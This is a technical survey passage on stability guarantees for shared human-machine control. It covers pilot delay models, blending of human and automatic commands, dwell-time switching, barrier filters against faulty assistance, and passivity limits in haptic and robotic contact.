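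For higher gains, the limit depends on the delay and has to be computed. Yucelen and colleagues combine the reference model and the pilot into one equation of the same form as the car's, with matrices in place of m and b. Its solutions are made up of terms of the form e^(st), and the loop is stable if every s has a negative real part. There are infinitely many values of s, but stability depends only on those with the largest real parts, so software approximates those. The matrices describe only the reference model and the pilot, so an engineer can compute the limit without knowing how the real aircraft differs from the model.

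As an example, they simulate the pitch control of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet. With one setting of the controller, the loop is stable if the pilot's delay is 0.2 seconds and unstable if it is 0.5. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it is stable at a pilot gain of 4 and unstable at 5. These conditions cause some pilot-induced oscillations, in which pilot and aircraft drive each other into growing swings.

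Making a controller gentler can destabilize the loop. When Yucelen and colleagues made the controller use the elevator more and more sparingly, the loop went from stable to unstable and back to stable. A longer pilot delay widened the unstable range. The simulations agreed with the computed limits, but they used the same pilot model as the calculation, so they check the mathematics but not whether the model matches a real pilot. A 2020 patent, *Validating and computing stability limits of human-in-the-loop adaptive control systems*, turns the calculation into an acceptance test, which a controller passes if its expected operating conditions lie within the computed limit.

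Eraslan and Yildiz apply the method to a drone with flexible arms, whose operator reacts to altitude errors after 0.2 seconds. The operator responds to both the present error and the accumulated error, and the response to accumulated error prevents the loop from being stable at every delay. The unstable settings form two separate regions, a large one where the operator responds strongly to the present error and a small one where that response is very weak.

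In one simulation, two of the four rotors lost 75 and 50 per cent of their effectiveness in mid-flight. The altitude error was 3.435 with the operator in the loop and 3.436 without. We can infer little about the operator from this comparison, because Eraslan and Yildiz measured the error against the reference model, which was following the operator's late commands.

Later work extends the analysis to more complicated machines. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems with Inner and Outer Feedback Control Loops* (Arabi, Yucelen and colleagues, 2019) places a guidance loop between the person and the adaptive controller. *A generalized human-in-the-loop stability analysis* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2022) covers aircraft with more control surfaces than they need.

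The pilots in most of these models have fixed gains, although real pilots adapt. Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, model a pilot who adjusts until pilot and aircraft together behave like the running equation with m at zero. They estimate from older experiments that b is about 4.3 per second for slowly moving targets when the machine's speed is proportional to the command. At that gain, the loop is stable for delays up to 0.37 seconds. The modeled pilot knows their own delay and predicts where the aircraft will be when the command takes effect. The theorem guarantees stable tracking up to some maximum delay but doesn't give its value.

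In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) put an adapting pilot in a loop around an adaptive controller and limit the pilot's command, because a control stick has limited travel. This limit is enough to keep the reference model, and so the aircraft, within bounds, just as limited strength kept the late driver in the lane. The delay determines how closely the aircraft follows the desired path. A pilot who adapts faster has a smaller guaranteed error bound but can tolerate less delay, so Habboush and Yildiz recommend adapting as fast as the delay allows.

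### Lag that varies and messages that go missing

All of these proofs assume a constant delay, but people's response times vary, and radio links lose messages. Pang and colleagues model both. In their system, a controller sends a command at every time step, a person sends commands less often, and any command may fail to arrive. The person's lag switches at random between values such as short and long, with probabilities that depend on the current value.

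Their proof doesn't need to know how the person or the controller decides. It assumes only that each time step multiplies the size of the deviation by at most a fixed factor, which depends on whose commands arrive. They estimated these factors in an experiment with a simulated pole balanced on a cart:

| Commands that arrive | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0134 |
| Machine's only | 0.7949 |
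| Human's only | 1.0196 |
| Both | 0.5271 |

Let L be the number of steps from one human command that arrives to the next. Let q be the average factor for a step without a human command, taking into account how often the machine's command fails, and let r be the same average for a step with one. By Theorem 1, the system is stable if

(average of q^L) × r < 1

The condition requires the deviation to shrink on average from one human command to the next. A system that meets it is stable, meaning that the expected deviation, added up over all time, is finite. A system that fails it may still be stable.

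The average lag is not enough to check this condition. In a numerical example, Pang and colleagues compare operators who are fast (5 steps) half the time and slow (25 steps) the other half. Operators who alternate often are the easiest to accommodate, and those who stay slow for long stretches are the hardest. To see why, suppose deviations grow by 1.5 per cent per step without human help, and the radio loses one command, so that two lags pass before the next one arrives. If the operator is fast once and slow once, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.56 over 30 steps. If the operator is either fast twice or slow twice, with equal probability, the factor is 1.16 or 2.11, which averages 1.63. The average is higher because growth compounds, so a long gap increases the deviation by more than a short gap reduces it.

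In the cart-pole experiment, a controller balanced the pole by pushing the cart, but it didn't know that a 5-kilogram weight kept appearing on the cart. A human operator watched the simulation and pressed a key to remove the weight. The operator's lag was about 0.15 seconds for 37 per cent of the time and 0.35 seconds for the rest. The left side of the condition was 0.3539 with both active, 0.8594 with the controller alone and 3.3088 with the operator alone. The pole's angle settled fastest with both active and grew with the operator alone.

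The controller satisfied its condition without help, so the experiment shows a person speeding up a stable system, not stabilizing an unstable one. The values 0.3539 and 0.8594 don't show how much the operator helped, because they cover cycles of different lengths, one between human commands and the other between machine commands. Lag doesn't explain the operator's poor result when working alone. Removing the weight does not balance the pole, and both human-only factors were above 1, so even an instant response would have failed the condition. Pang and colleagues also took each factor from the largest value in their recordings, and a longer experiment might produce larger values.

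A more serious limitation is that the factors don't depend on how late the human command is. In this model a slow operator intervenes less often, but a late intervention does as much good as a prompt one. That is reasonable for removing a weight, which is the right action whether it takes 0.15 or 0.35 seconds, but not for a driver whose pull arrives after the car has crossed the centre. To cover that driver, the factors would have to allow for the worst effect of a command at the longest possible lag, and they could then easily be too large to satisfy the condition.

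## Proofs about blending human and automatic commands

Many shared controllers don't add the two commands, as the running equation does, but compute a weighted average:

u = (1 − w) u_a + w u_h

Here u_a is the automation's command, u_h is the person's, and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) calls this linear blending and describes it as the de facto standard for shared control, especially in powered wheelchairs. The weights here multiply commands, but scaling the forces between bodies in contact can also make a system lose its passivity.

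Adding the commands combines the automation's recovery rate of 0.5 per second with the driver's 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Averaging them with equal weights gives only 0.4, so the car recovers more slowly with a helpful driver than with the automation alone.

Averaging commands works better than adding them when the commands are late. Two controllers that each respond to the car's position one second ago, with a gain of 1 per second, are each stable on their own because a one-second delay allows any gain below π/2, or about 1.57. Adding their commands raises the gain to 2 and makes the car swing wider and wider, while averaging them keeps the gain at 1 and the loop stable. But averaging gives a lower gain than adding, and some machines become unstable when the gain is too low.

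### Averaging two stable controllers

A slightly more realistic car shows how this happens. Suppose the command u sets how fast the steering wheel turns. The wheel's angle sets how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading sets how fast the car moves sideways. In suitable units, u then equals the third derivative of the deviation x, and engineers call such a machine a triple integrator. Each party computes its command from the car's sideways acceleration, speed and position:

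u = −p x″ − q x′ − c x

The solutions are again made up of terms e^(st), where s solves s³ + ps² + qs + c = 0. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, deviations die out exactly when p, q and c are all positive and p × q is larger than c.

Let the driver steer vigorously and the automation gently:

| Controller | Polynomial | p × q | c | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | s³ + 10s² + 10s + 99 | 100 | 99 | Yes |
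| Automation | s³ + 0.1s² + 0.1s + 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Equal average | s³ + 5.05s² + 5.05s + 49.5 | 25.5 | 49.5 | No |

When the two commands are averaged, the car swings from side to side every 2.1 seconds, and each swing is about twice as wide as the one before. The automation contributes so little that averaging almost halves the driver's gains. As a result, c, p and q each fall by about half, and the product pq falls to about a quarter. The driver's strong response to position needs equally strong responses to speed and acceleration to restrain it, and averaging reduces that restraint more than it reduces the response to position.

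Adjusting the weight hardly helps, because the blend is unstable whenever the driver's share is between about 0.005 and 99 per cent. The plain sum is stable, since c is 99, which is less than 10.1² (about 102). The driver in this example is close to the stability limit, but the equal average is still unstable when c is 60, which gives the driver a comfortable margin.

Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, give a counterexample for the same machine with different numbers. They also prove that when a controller uses all of a machine's state variables to set one input, its stabilising gains form a single connected region. A designer can therefore always move from one stable controller to another through stable settings, though not always in a straight line. In the car, the designer could first lower c from 99 to 0.005, then lower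 p and q. Such a route may not exist for a controller that measures a single output and has one adjustable gain, because its stable gains can fall into separate ranges with unstable gains between them.

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) contains a counterexample with a different mechanism. 

In that paper's example, a machine has three state variables and three inputs, and either controller alone brings every error to exactly zero within three time steps. One controller turns an error in the third variable into one ten times larger in the first, then passes that to the second, where it disappears. The other does the same from the second variable to the first and then to the third. Averaging the two controllers' commands connects these chains into a loop, so an error in the first variable returns to it five times larger after two steps.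 Errors therefore grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step.

The problem doesn't appear in simpler examples. With a single variable, averaging two controllers averages two positive recovery rates, so the result is also positive. With two variables and one input, the polynomial is s² + qs + c, which is stable whenever q and c are positive, and averaging keeps both positive. Bu and colleagues prove that averaging is safe in this case. With two inputs it is no longer safe, because the two variables can then pass errors to each other. Standard test problems can also be misleading. Henrion and Šebek (2008), in *Plane geometry and convexity of polynomial stability regions*, note that stabilising controllers generally don't form a convex set (one that contains the average of any two members), but often seem to in benchmark problems with two adjustable parameters.

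Averaging is safe if both controllers reduce the same measure of the deviation. Such a measure, called a Lyapunov function, behaves like energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the machine responds in proportion to its command, then

rate of change of V under the blend = (1 − w) × (rate under the automation) + w × (rate under the person)

If both rates on the right are negative, so is the one on the left, for every weight, even one that changes from moment to moment. In the one-variable car, x² is such a measure for any driver who steers the right way without delay. Every stable linear controller has its own measure, but two controllers may not share one. The vigorous driver and the gentle automation don't, because their average is unstable. Finding a shared measure also requires a model of the person's controller, which changes with their attention and habits.

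### Averaging two safe paths

Avoiding collisions raises the same difficulty, because the safe paths around an obstacle don't form a convex set either. Suppose a driver plans to pass 1.5 metres to the left of the middle of a fallen branch, and the automation plans to pass 1.5 metres to the right. Any path within one metre of the middle hits the branch. An equal blend steers the car into the middle, and any blend that gives the driver a share between one sixth and five sixths also hits the branch.

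Trautman makes this argument about robots moving through crowds and around obstacles. If the human and automatic commands have similar weights, the blend of two safe paths may be unsafe. If the automation has most of the weight, it overrides the person even when their choice was good. If the person has most of the weight, they get little help.

Trautman traces the problem to the assumption that one bell curve describes the paths the automation would accept and another describes how far the robot may depart from the person's command. Under that assumption, the path that best satisfies both is exactly a weighted average of the automation's preferred path and the person's command, with more weight on the person when the automation's curve is wide. But if the automation could pass on either side of a branch, its curve has two peaks, and the average may fall in the valley between them. Trautman's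 Theorem 6.1 states that when either party's curve has several peaks, blending is in general not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement. "Best" here means most probable under the model, so the theorem doesn't establish how often blending causes collisions, and Trautman ran no experiments.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) later did find such collisions in simulation. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, they searched for failures of a robot arm that helps a joystick user reach for an object. They varied the scene and the user's commands, and kept the worst scenario they found for each combination of conditions. If the user's command and the robot's pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle, the arm followed the blended command and hit it, even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly. The search looked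 for failures on purpose, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

### Choosing jointly

Trautman instead compares whole combinations of human and robot paths and picks the most probable one. In the branch example, suppose the automation gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4. The method multiplies each probability by a score for agreement with the driver, which is 1 for an identical path and falls off quickly with distance. If the right-hand path is 3 metres from the driver's and has a score of 0.011, its result is 0.007, while the left-hand path matches the driver's and stays at 0.4. The car goes left, as the driver wanted, and the automation can help it follow that path accurately.

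A designer could instead keep the average and add a rule that ignores unsafe human commands. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes how this rule could cause problems. A robot is waiting behind a crowd at a lift when its operator hears that a service lift is coming and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The rule rejects the command because people are in the way, and the robot moves slowly along the wall. When the crowd moves into its lift, the robot gets caught between the people and the lift. A joint method would have kept the route through the crowd as an unlikely option, and the operator's command would have shifted the choice towards that route.

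A person using a joint method can only influence the choice among paths that the automation already considers possible. Trautman presents this as an advantage in a thought experiment where a startled driver jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, because the automation gives no probability to any path there. But the advantage depends on the automation having considered the right route. If a faulty sensor reports a wall across the only safe exit, the driver has no authority to take that exit.

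Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested another alternative, hindsight optimization, which treats the user's commands as evidence about the goal and plans the movement itself. It avoided the obstacles that the blended arm hit. However, when one bottle stood directly behind another, it sometimes stopped at the wrong one, even with an almost perfect user. As the arm passed the nearer bottle, the algorithm assigned a high probability to that bottle being the goal, and its command towards the bottle cancelled the user's. This happened because the cost function dropped near each object, and removing that drop solved the problem. A user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have to counteract the robot's commands. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm.

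Barrier constraints, which Yang and colleagues use to keep a robot arm clear of obstacles, partly solve the problem with averaging. At any position, such a constraint puts a linear limit on the command, so if the driver's command and the automation's both respect the limit, their average does too. A car following the average can't hit the branch, but it may brake to a halt in front of it while the driver steers one way and the automation the other.

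### Weights that change over time

So far the weight has been fixed. If it changes, even a two-variable machine with one input can become unstable. Suppose the automation holds the car in its lane like a soft spring and the driver like a stiff one, with the same light damping:

x″ = −x − 0.1x′ (soft) and x″ = −4x − 0.1x′ (stiff)

Each controller is stable, and so is every fixed average of the two. But suppose the soft controller acts whenever the car moves away from the centre, and the stiff one acts whenever it comes back. The car then drifts far out against the soft spring and the stiff spring pulls it back hard, so it crosses the centre about 78 per cent faster each time.

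One way to prevent this is to switch less often. Each controller has its own energy measure, x′² + x² for the soft one and x′² + 4x² for the stiff one. Switching from soft to stiff can multiply the measured energy by up to four, because the stiff measure gives x² four times the weight. Between switches the energy falls by about 10 per cent per second. If the average time between switches, which control theorists call the dwell time, is about seven seconds, the energy lost between switches outweighs the increases caused by switching.

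Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo (2016), in *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver*, apply the idea to a simulated car whose driver takes over from a lane-keeping system to change lanes. They computed that an average dwell time of at least 5.13 seconds guarantees stability for their models of the car, the automation and the driver. In one simulation, control switched every second, and steering torque and sideways acceleration oscillated throughout the 30-second run. In another, the automation steered for 5 seconds, the driver for 15 and the automation again for 10, and the oscillations quickly died out.

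In the first simulation, the oscillation persists but doesn't diverge, and the dwell-time condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. The 5.13-second figure is for one driver with a gain of 1 and a look-ahead distance of 15 metres. When Kaustubh and colleagues raised the gain to 2 to represent a stressed driver, handing over late in the lane change caused severe oscillations. In an emergency, a stressed driver might well grab the wheel and let go within two seconds.

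The driver can also switch between behaviours. Wu and colleagues model these switches as random, with a frequency that depends on the difficulty of the task, and design the automation to keep a lane change stable despite them. *Multiple Controller Switching Concept for Human-Machine Shared Control* describes a supervisor that moves authority smoothly between two lane-keeping controllers, and gives a Lyapunov stability argument that covers the car and driver together.

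### Automation that adapts to the person

Some designers derive the automation's share from game theory instead of choosing a weight. They give each party a penalty that combines its errors with its effort, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of controllers in which neither party can lower its penalty by changing only its own controller. When the machine is linear and the penalties are quadratic, each party's command is a gain multiplied by the deviation.

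The automation's best gain depends on the person's gain, which changes with the automation. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, handles this by estimating the person's gain continuously during operation, weighting recent measurements more heavily. The method then finds the cost function that would explain that gain and sets the automation's gain to suit an overall objective for the pair.

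Varga simulated a road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm. The operator guided the arm while the automation steered the vehicle. Halfway through the two-minute run, the simulated operator became less attentive, and the operator's gain on the arm's error fell from 3.16 to 0.72. The automation compensated by recalculating its own gain every second, and the arm's typical error was about a tenth of that with fixed automation. An experiment with a real person at a joystick also showed smaller errors, but Varga leaves a statistical test to a larger study.

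At each time step, Varga checks whether the loop would be stable if its current gains stayed fixed. The soft and stiff springs pass this check at every moment, yet the car still swings wider and wider, so passing it doesn't prove that a loop with changing gains is stable. The check also uses an estimate of the human gain. Varga acknowledges that a poor estimate could threaten stability and that analysing this case requires other methods.

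In *SoftNash*, Inui and Ryu (2025) let the designer set how readily the automation yields to the person, whereas Varga's automation does more when the person does less. They study virtual fixtures, which are forces that guide a hand-held tool along a path and often make users feel that they are fighting the machine. The automation's objective includes a penalty, τ, for departing from a scaled copy of the person's command. At τ = 0 the automation optimizes only for accuracy, and as τ grows, it corrects less and follows the person more closely.

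In the simplest case, with suitable units, the automation's gain is its full value divided by 1 + τ. Suppose deviations grow on their own at 0.5 per second, and the automation at full strength removes them at 1.5 per second. The automation can stabilise the machine alone at τ = 1, but not above τ = 2, where the person has to supply the remaining correction. Inui and Ryu say that their method preserves stability, but their analysis supports this only for small to moderate τ. They note that stability increasingly depends on the human as τ becomes very large.

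Twelve people tried the method by following a moving target with a stylus for 60 seconds at a time:

| Assistance | Typical error | Workload (0–100) | Sense of agency (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 mm | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| τ = 8 | about 14 mm | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| None | about 15 mm | 65.0 | 6.37 |

Moderate softness preserved the conventional fixture's accuracy and cut the workload by more than a third. But a stylus stays stable when the assistance weakens, so the larger errors at τ = 8 come from reduced help rather than instability. The trial can't show what would happen with a machine that needs the automation to stay stable.

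### When faulty automation corrupts the arbitration

Varga estimates the person from a loop in which the automation is already acting, so faulty automation could distort the estimate. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, identify this weakness in systems that adjust assistance to the operator's workload. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of unsafe automation that kept intervening.

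They start from their own 2025 method, in which the aircraft receives the plain sum of the pilot's command and the automation's. The method measures workload by the size of the pilot's command and how fast it changes, and keeps that workload between two limits. The lower limit matters because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. The method can fail because both limits adapt to the flight. If a fault makes the assistance drift, the aircraft drifts with it and the pilot's workload changes. The limits are calculated from the same disturbed flight, so they move with the workload and the system keeps admitting the faulty command.

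The new method calculates the limits from a flight without assistance:

1. When the assistance switches on, the computer starts a simulation of the same pilot flying the same aircraft alone towards the same targets.
2. It compares the real flight with the simulated one. In the model, only the assistance can cause a difference between them.
3. It sets a maximum for this difference, so the real flight has to stay inside a tube around the simulated one.
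4. It calculates the workload limits from the simulated pilot, with enough room for any difference that the tube allows. A fault in the assistance can't move them.
5. At each moment, it applies the assistance closest to what the automation requested that respects both workload limits and the tube.

The last step always has a solution, because zero assistance meets every condition. In the running example, suppose the driver alone removes deviations at 0.3 per second, and the tube allows the real car to be up to 20 centimetres from the simulated one. At the edge of the tube, the automation may push the car outward at no more than 0.06 metres per second. If the automation disengages, the driver closes the gap at 0.3 per second. Uzun and Yildiz prove that a flight that starts within the limits stays within them.

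They tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The working assistance was a copy of the pilot model, and they also simulated four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot alone:

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
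| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault. Amplified assistance, which made the unfiltered loop unstable, even became beneficial with the filter. But the filter also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked. It altered the command 58 per cent of the time when nothing was wrong, because the tube restricts helpful departures as well as harmful ones.

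The simulated pilot in the reference flight was identical to the one flying the aircraft. A real pilot would differ from the model, and the computer would also need the pitch angle the pilot was aiming for. The equations also leave out wind, so a gust would move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, and the filter would attribute the difference to the automation.

The guarantee depends most on the assumption that the pilot can fly the aircraft stably without the assistance. Uzun and Yildiz justify this by assuming a well-trained pilot, and the F-16's inner flight controller keeps running after the assistance disengages. If the pilot cannot fly stably without the assistance, removing it may not keep the flight inside the tube. For the driver with a gain of 2 who reacts one second late, disengaging the automation would start the oscillation.

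## Proofs about physical contact: impedance and passivity

When a driver holds the steering wheel, the force between the hands and the wheel both affects the wheel's motion and depends on it. The driver's arms therefore become part of the mechanism, like a spring bolted to the steering column, and change how the car responds even if the driver doesn't intend to correct it.

According to *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction* (Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen, 2018), two systems that are each stable alone can become unstable when they touch, and an unstable robot can become stable when a person takes hold of it. A test with nobody touching the robot therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to hold.

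Engineers control contact in two main ways. An impedance controller measures motion and applies a force in response, like a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches. An admittance controller measures force and moves the robot in response, so a light push can move a heavy robot as if it were a small trolley. Admittance control can easily simulate a rigid surface but has trouble simulating a light object, and the reverse is true of impedance control.

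### The passivity theorem

A passive system never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has taken in since. Springs, weights and dampers are passive, but a motor with a power supply may not be.

Let F be the force that the arm applies to a robot's handle and v the handle's velocity. The power F v then flows from the arm into the robot. If both are passive, the energy stored in each grows no faster than the power it receives:

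dV_robot/dt ≤ F v and dV_arm/dt ≤ −F v

Adding the two inequalities gives d(V_robot + V_arm)/dt ≤ 0. The total energy cannot grow, so an oscillation cannot grow either, and damping in the arm or the robot makes it die out. This is the passivity theorem for two systems in contact. The person can still add energy by pushing deliberately, but the theorem counts that push as an outside force and only the arm's reactions as part of the loop.

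The proof doesn't use the arm's mass, stiffness or damping, so it holds for a child's loose grip and an adult's tight one.

The theorem still assumes that the arm's reactions are passive, which is not always true. Keemink and colleagues justify relying on it by pointing out that people hold passive objects every day without starting an oscillation. If the robot behaves like such an object, the person becomes responsible for stability.

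### Gripping harder

Suppose a worker guides a robot by its handle. A sensor measures the worker's force F, and software calculates how an object with virtual mass M and damping d would move under that force. The motors reach the calculated velocity v_d with a lag T, and the worker's arm acts as a spring of stiffness K. If x is the distance of the handle from the arm's resting position, then

M dv_d/dt + d v_d = F, T dv/dt + v = v_d, and F = −K x

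Since v is the rate of change of x, these combine into one equation:

MT x‴ + (M + dT) x″ + d x′ + K x = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the handle settles only if (M + dT) d is larger than MTK, or

K < d/T + d²/M

For M = 5 kilograms, d = 20 newton-seconds per metre and T = 0.05 seconds, the limit on grip stiffness is 480 newtons per metre. At a stiffness of 300, each swing of the handle is about 40 per cent smaller than the last. At 1,000, each swing is about twice as large as the last and a full swing takes half a second, so a worker who tightens their grip to stop the shaking makes it worse.

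The lag causes the instability. When the worker's arm is stiff, its force on the robot reverses quickly, while the motors are still responding to the earlier force. Without the lag, the robot would be passive and would stay stable however hard the worker gripped it.

The robot absorbs energy when someone shakes the handle more slowly than √(d/(MT)), here 8.9 radians per second, and adds energy when they shake it faster. An arm with a stiffness of 480 makes the handle swing at that rate. A stiffer arm makes it swing faster, so the robot adds energy to the oscillation.

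A real arm also has damping. If it adds 10 newton-seconds per metre, the limit rises to 720 newtons per metre. Doubling the robot's damping instead would raise the original limit to 1,120 newtons per metre, but the force needed to move the handle at a steady half a metre per second would also double, from 10 newtons to 20.

### A suit that relies on the wearer's stiffness

In other machines a stiffer joint helps. *A Task-Agnostic Control Strategy for Dynamic Assistance with Pneumatically Actuated Soft Exosuits* (Sepehri, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for an exosuit, a soft garment whose air-filled actuators help the wearer move. The controller uses positive feedback. When the wrist bends, the suit pushes it further in the same direction, so the wearer has less of the joint's resistance to overcome.

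Let θ be the wrist's angle, and let the controller's model say that the joint resists with a torque of bθ′ + kθ, where b is its damping and k its stiffness. The real joint resists λ times as much. The suit supplies a share 1 − α of the modelled torque, which leaves the wearer with

(λ + α − 1)(bθ′ + kθ)

If the model is exact, λ is 1 and the wearer supplies only the share α. Sepehri and colleagues show that stability is guaranteed only if λ + α is at least 1. Below 1, the suit pushes harder than the joint resists, and the wrist can diverge from its intended position. With α at 0.3, the value in their simulations, the real joint must be at least 70 per cent as stiff and as damped as the model.

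The suit's controller is not passive by itself, because it acts like a spring that pushes away from its resting position. The wearer's joint must be stiff enough to outweigh this push. Sepehri and colleagues propose fitting the model to a fully relaxed wearer, whose joint is at its softest. Any tensing then raises λ, and if an instability begins, they expect the wearer to stop it by tensing.

That expectation is plausible, but the stability condition doesn't prove it. The condition describes the person as a simple proportional controller and leaves out muscle delay and the slow flow of air into the actuators. A wearer also has to notice the instability in time to tense against it.

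Eight people without motor impairments, aged 19 to 30, tried the controller on a wrist rig with springs that imitated a stiff joint. The controller reduced the torque between wearer and rig by 73 per cent when they bent the wrist once every ten seconds, and by 28 per cent at 1.5 cycles per second. A simpler controller that compensated only for stiffness and hysteresis increased the torque by 12 per cent at the faster speed, because its assistance was out of phase with the movement. Without a filter that adapts to the wearer's speed, the new controller amplified sensor noise and made slow movements jerkier than they were with no assistance.

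The trial is therefore better evidence that the suit is useful on a rig than that it is stable in daily life. People recovering from a stroke may have involuntary movements or muscle spasms, which the controller cannot distinguish from intended movement.

### Virtual walls and sampling

A computer can break passivity even when it simulates a plain spring. A haptic device lets a person feel a simulated object through a handle. To simulate a wall, the device's computer measures how far the handle has moved past the wall's surface and pushes back in proportion. But it updates the force only once per sampling period, T_s, and holds it constant in between.

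The force is always slightly out of date, so it is too small as the person pushes into the wall and too large as they withdraw. At a steady speed v, the force corresponds on average to the handle's position half a sampling period (T_s/2) earlier, so for a wall of stiffness K the error is K v T_s/2 in each direction. Over a depth D, the person gets back K v T_s D more energy than they put in. Physical damping b in the device absorbs 2b v D over the round trip, so the device stays passive only if b is larger than K T_s/2.

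Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*, derived the exact condition. For a virtual wall made of a spring and a damper B, it is

b > K T_s/2 + B

If the real damping b is too small, some passive operator can make the device unstable. The simulated damper increases the real damping needed because its force acts in the wrong direction at the fastest oscillation the computer can represent.

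*Ultimate Passivity* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a virtual wall of stiffness 7,000 newtons per metre, run by a controller that updated 1,000 times a second. Without a virtual damper, Colgate and Schenkel's condition requires 3.5 newton-seconds per metre of physical damping, or 35 if the controller updates 100 times a second. The handle bounced repeatedly off the wall when no extra protection was active. The device's motors also cancelled friction that would otherwise have absorbed some of the energy.

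*A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, by Roberts, Moore and Colgate, closed a gap in the original derivation with a rigorous proof. It also extended the result to operators who are not passive. In the simplest case, an operator whose reactions amount to at most 1 newton-second per metre of negative damping raises the damping required for Guo and colleagues' wall from 3.5 to 4.5 newton-seconds per metre, because the device has to supply the damping that the operator lacks.

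### Weights that create energy

Shared controllers often multiply forces by a weight that changes over time. Suppose a virtual spring of 1,000 newtons per metre pulls a tool towards a target, and the automation's weight is 0.2. The user feels a spring of 200 newtons per metre and stores 0.25 joules in it by pulling the tool 5 centimetres away. If the weight then rises to 1 while the user holds the tool still, the spring stores 1.25 joules. The user did no work to add the extra joule, but feels it when the tool springs back. The car that drifted out against a soft spring and came back on a stiff one gained energy in the same way.

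In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) calculate that one joule can accelerate a robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms at its tip to more than 0.6 metres per second. They cite a recommended limit of 0.25 metres per second for robots that work alongside people.

A physical lever doesn't have this problem. If it passes on a fifth of a force, it also passes on a fifth of the motion in the other direction, so the power is the same on both sides. Software that scales only the force breaks this balance. In *Passive arbitration in adaptive shared control of robots* (2022), Balachandran, De Stefano and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found that an existing passive method for scaling forces let the robot's position drift. They therefore treated a changing weight as a change in the stiffness of a virtual spring, and kept that change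 passive with a method that needs no model of the robot.

Mühlbauer and colleagues, also at the Center, extend the idea to weights and stiffnesses that couple several directions. In one dimension, a spring stretched by x gains energy at the rate ½ x² dK/dt when its stiffness K rises. A virtual damper with coefficient c removes energy at the rate c v². The controller lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the damper can pay for it:

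½ x² dK/dt ≤ c v²

If the tool is 5 centimetres from its target and moves at 0.1 metres per second, a damper with a coefficient of 50 removes half a watt. The stiffness can then rise by up to 400 newtons per metre each second. If the tool is not moving, the stiffness cannot rise.

The robot therefore stays still when someone switches the guidance on, and starts to move only when the user moves it. Mühlbauer and colleagues consider this a safety feature, but it may also delay help. In one test, the controller commanded a higher stiffness while the robot was pressing against a hard surface, and the stiffness began to rise only about two seconds later, once the robot could move. To allow motion without a user, the designer can supply a small energy budget, such as 0.2 joules at no more than 0.3 watts.

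A second version leaves the requested stiffness alone and reduces the stretch of the virtual spring, as a lever would. This preserves the proportions between the stiffnesses in different directions, but it can weaken guidance in a direction where nothing has changed. Limiting the rise in stiffness avoids this weakening but alters the proportions.

They compared their methods with two established ones. An energy tank keeps a record of energy that the damping has removed and spends it later on actions that need energy. Time-domain passivity control keeps a running account of the energy and adds damping when the account turns negative. The table gives the energy each method created in breach of Mühlbauer and colleagues' passivity condition:

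| Method | Starting the guidance | Impact with a hard surface |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | not reported | 1.75 J |
| Energy tank | 0.036 J | 1.17 J |
| Time-domain passivity control | 0.033 J | 1.01 J |
| Their two methods | 0.002 J | about 0.016 J |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the energy tank, which is designed to use energy stored earlier, while the condition is based only on the power available at each moment. But the difference is not only in how energy is counted, because the robot with the tank jumped when the guidance started, and its spring switched rapidly on and off once the tank was empty.

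The guarantee also depends on what counts as an outside source of energy. A moving target can stretch the virtual spring and add energy, and under the theorem this energy counts as coming from outside, just as the energy from a user's push does. If the target stands still and the designer has supplied no energy budget, the robot moves only at the user's initiative.

### What passivity costs

Requiring passivity can severely limit how light a robot can be made to feel. Keemink and colleagues analyse an admittance controller meant to make a 10-kilogram robot feel like 2 kilograms. With feedback alone, the robot is passive only if its virtual mass is at least 9.5 kilograms. The controller also has to omit the term that accumulates past errors, even though that term helps overcome friction. Smoothing the force sensor's signal with a time constant of 0.05 seconds raises the minimum virtual mass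 to about 14.5 kilograms, which is more than the robot's actual mass.

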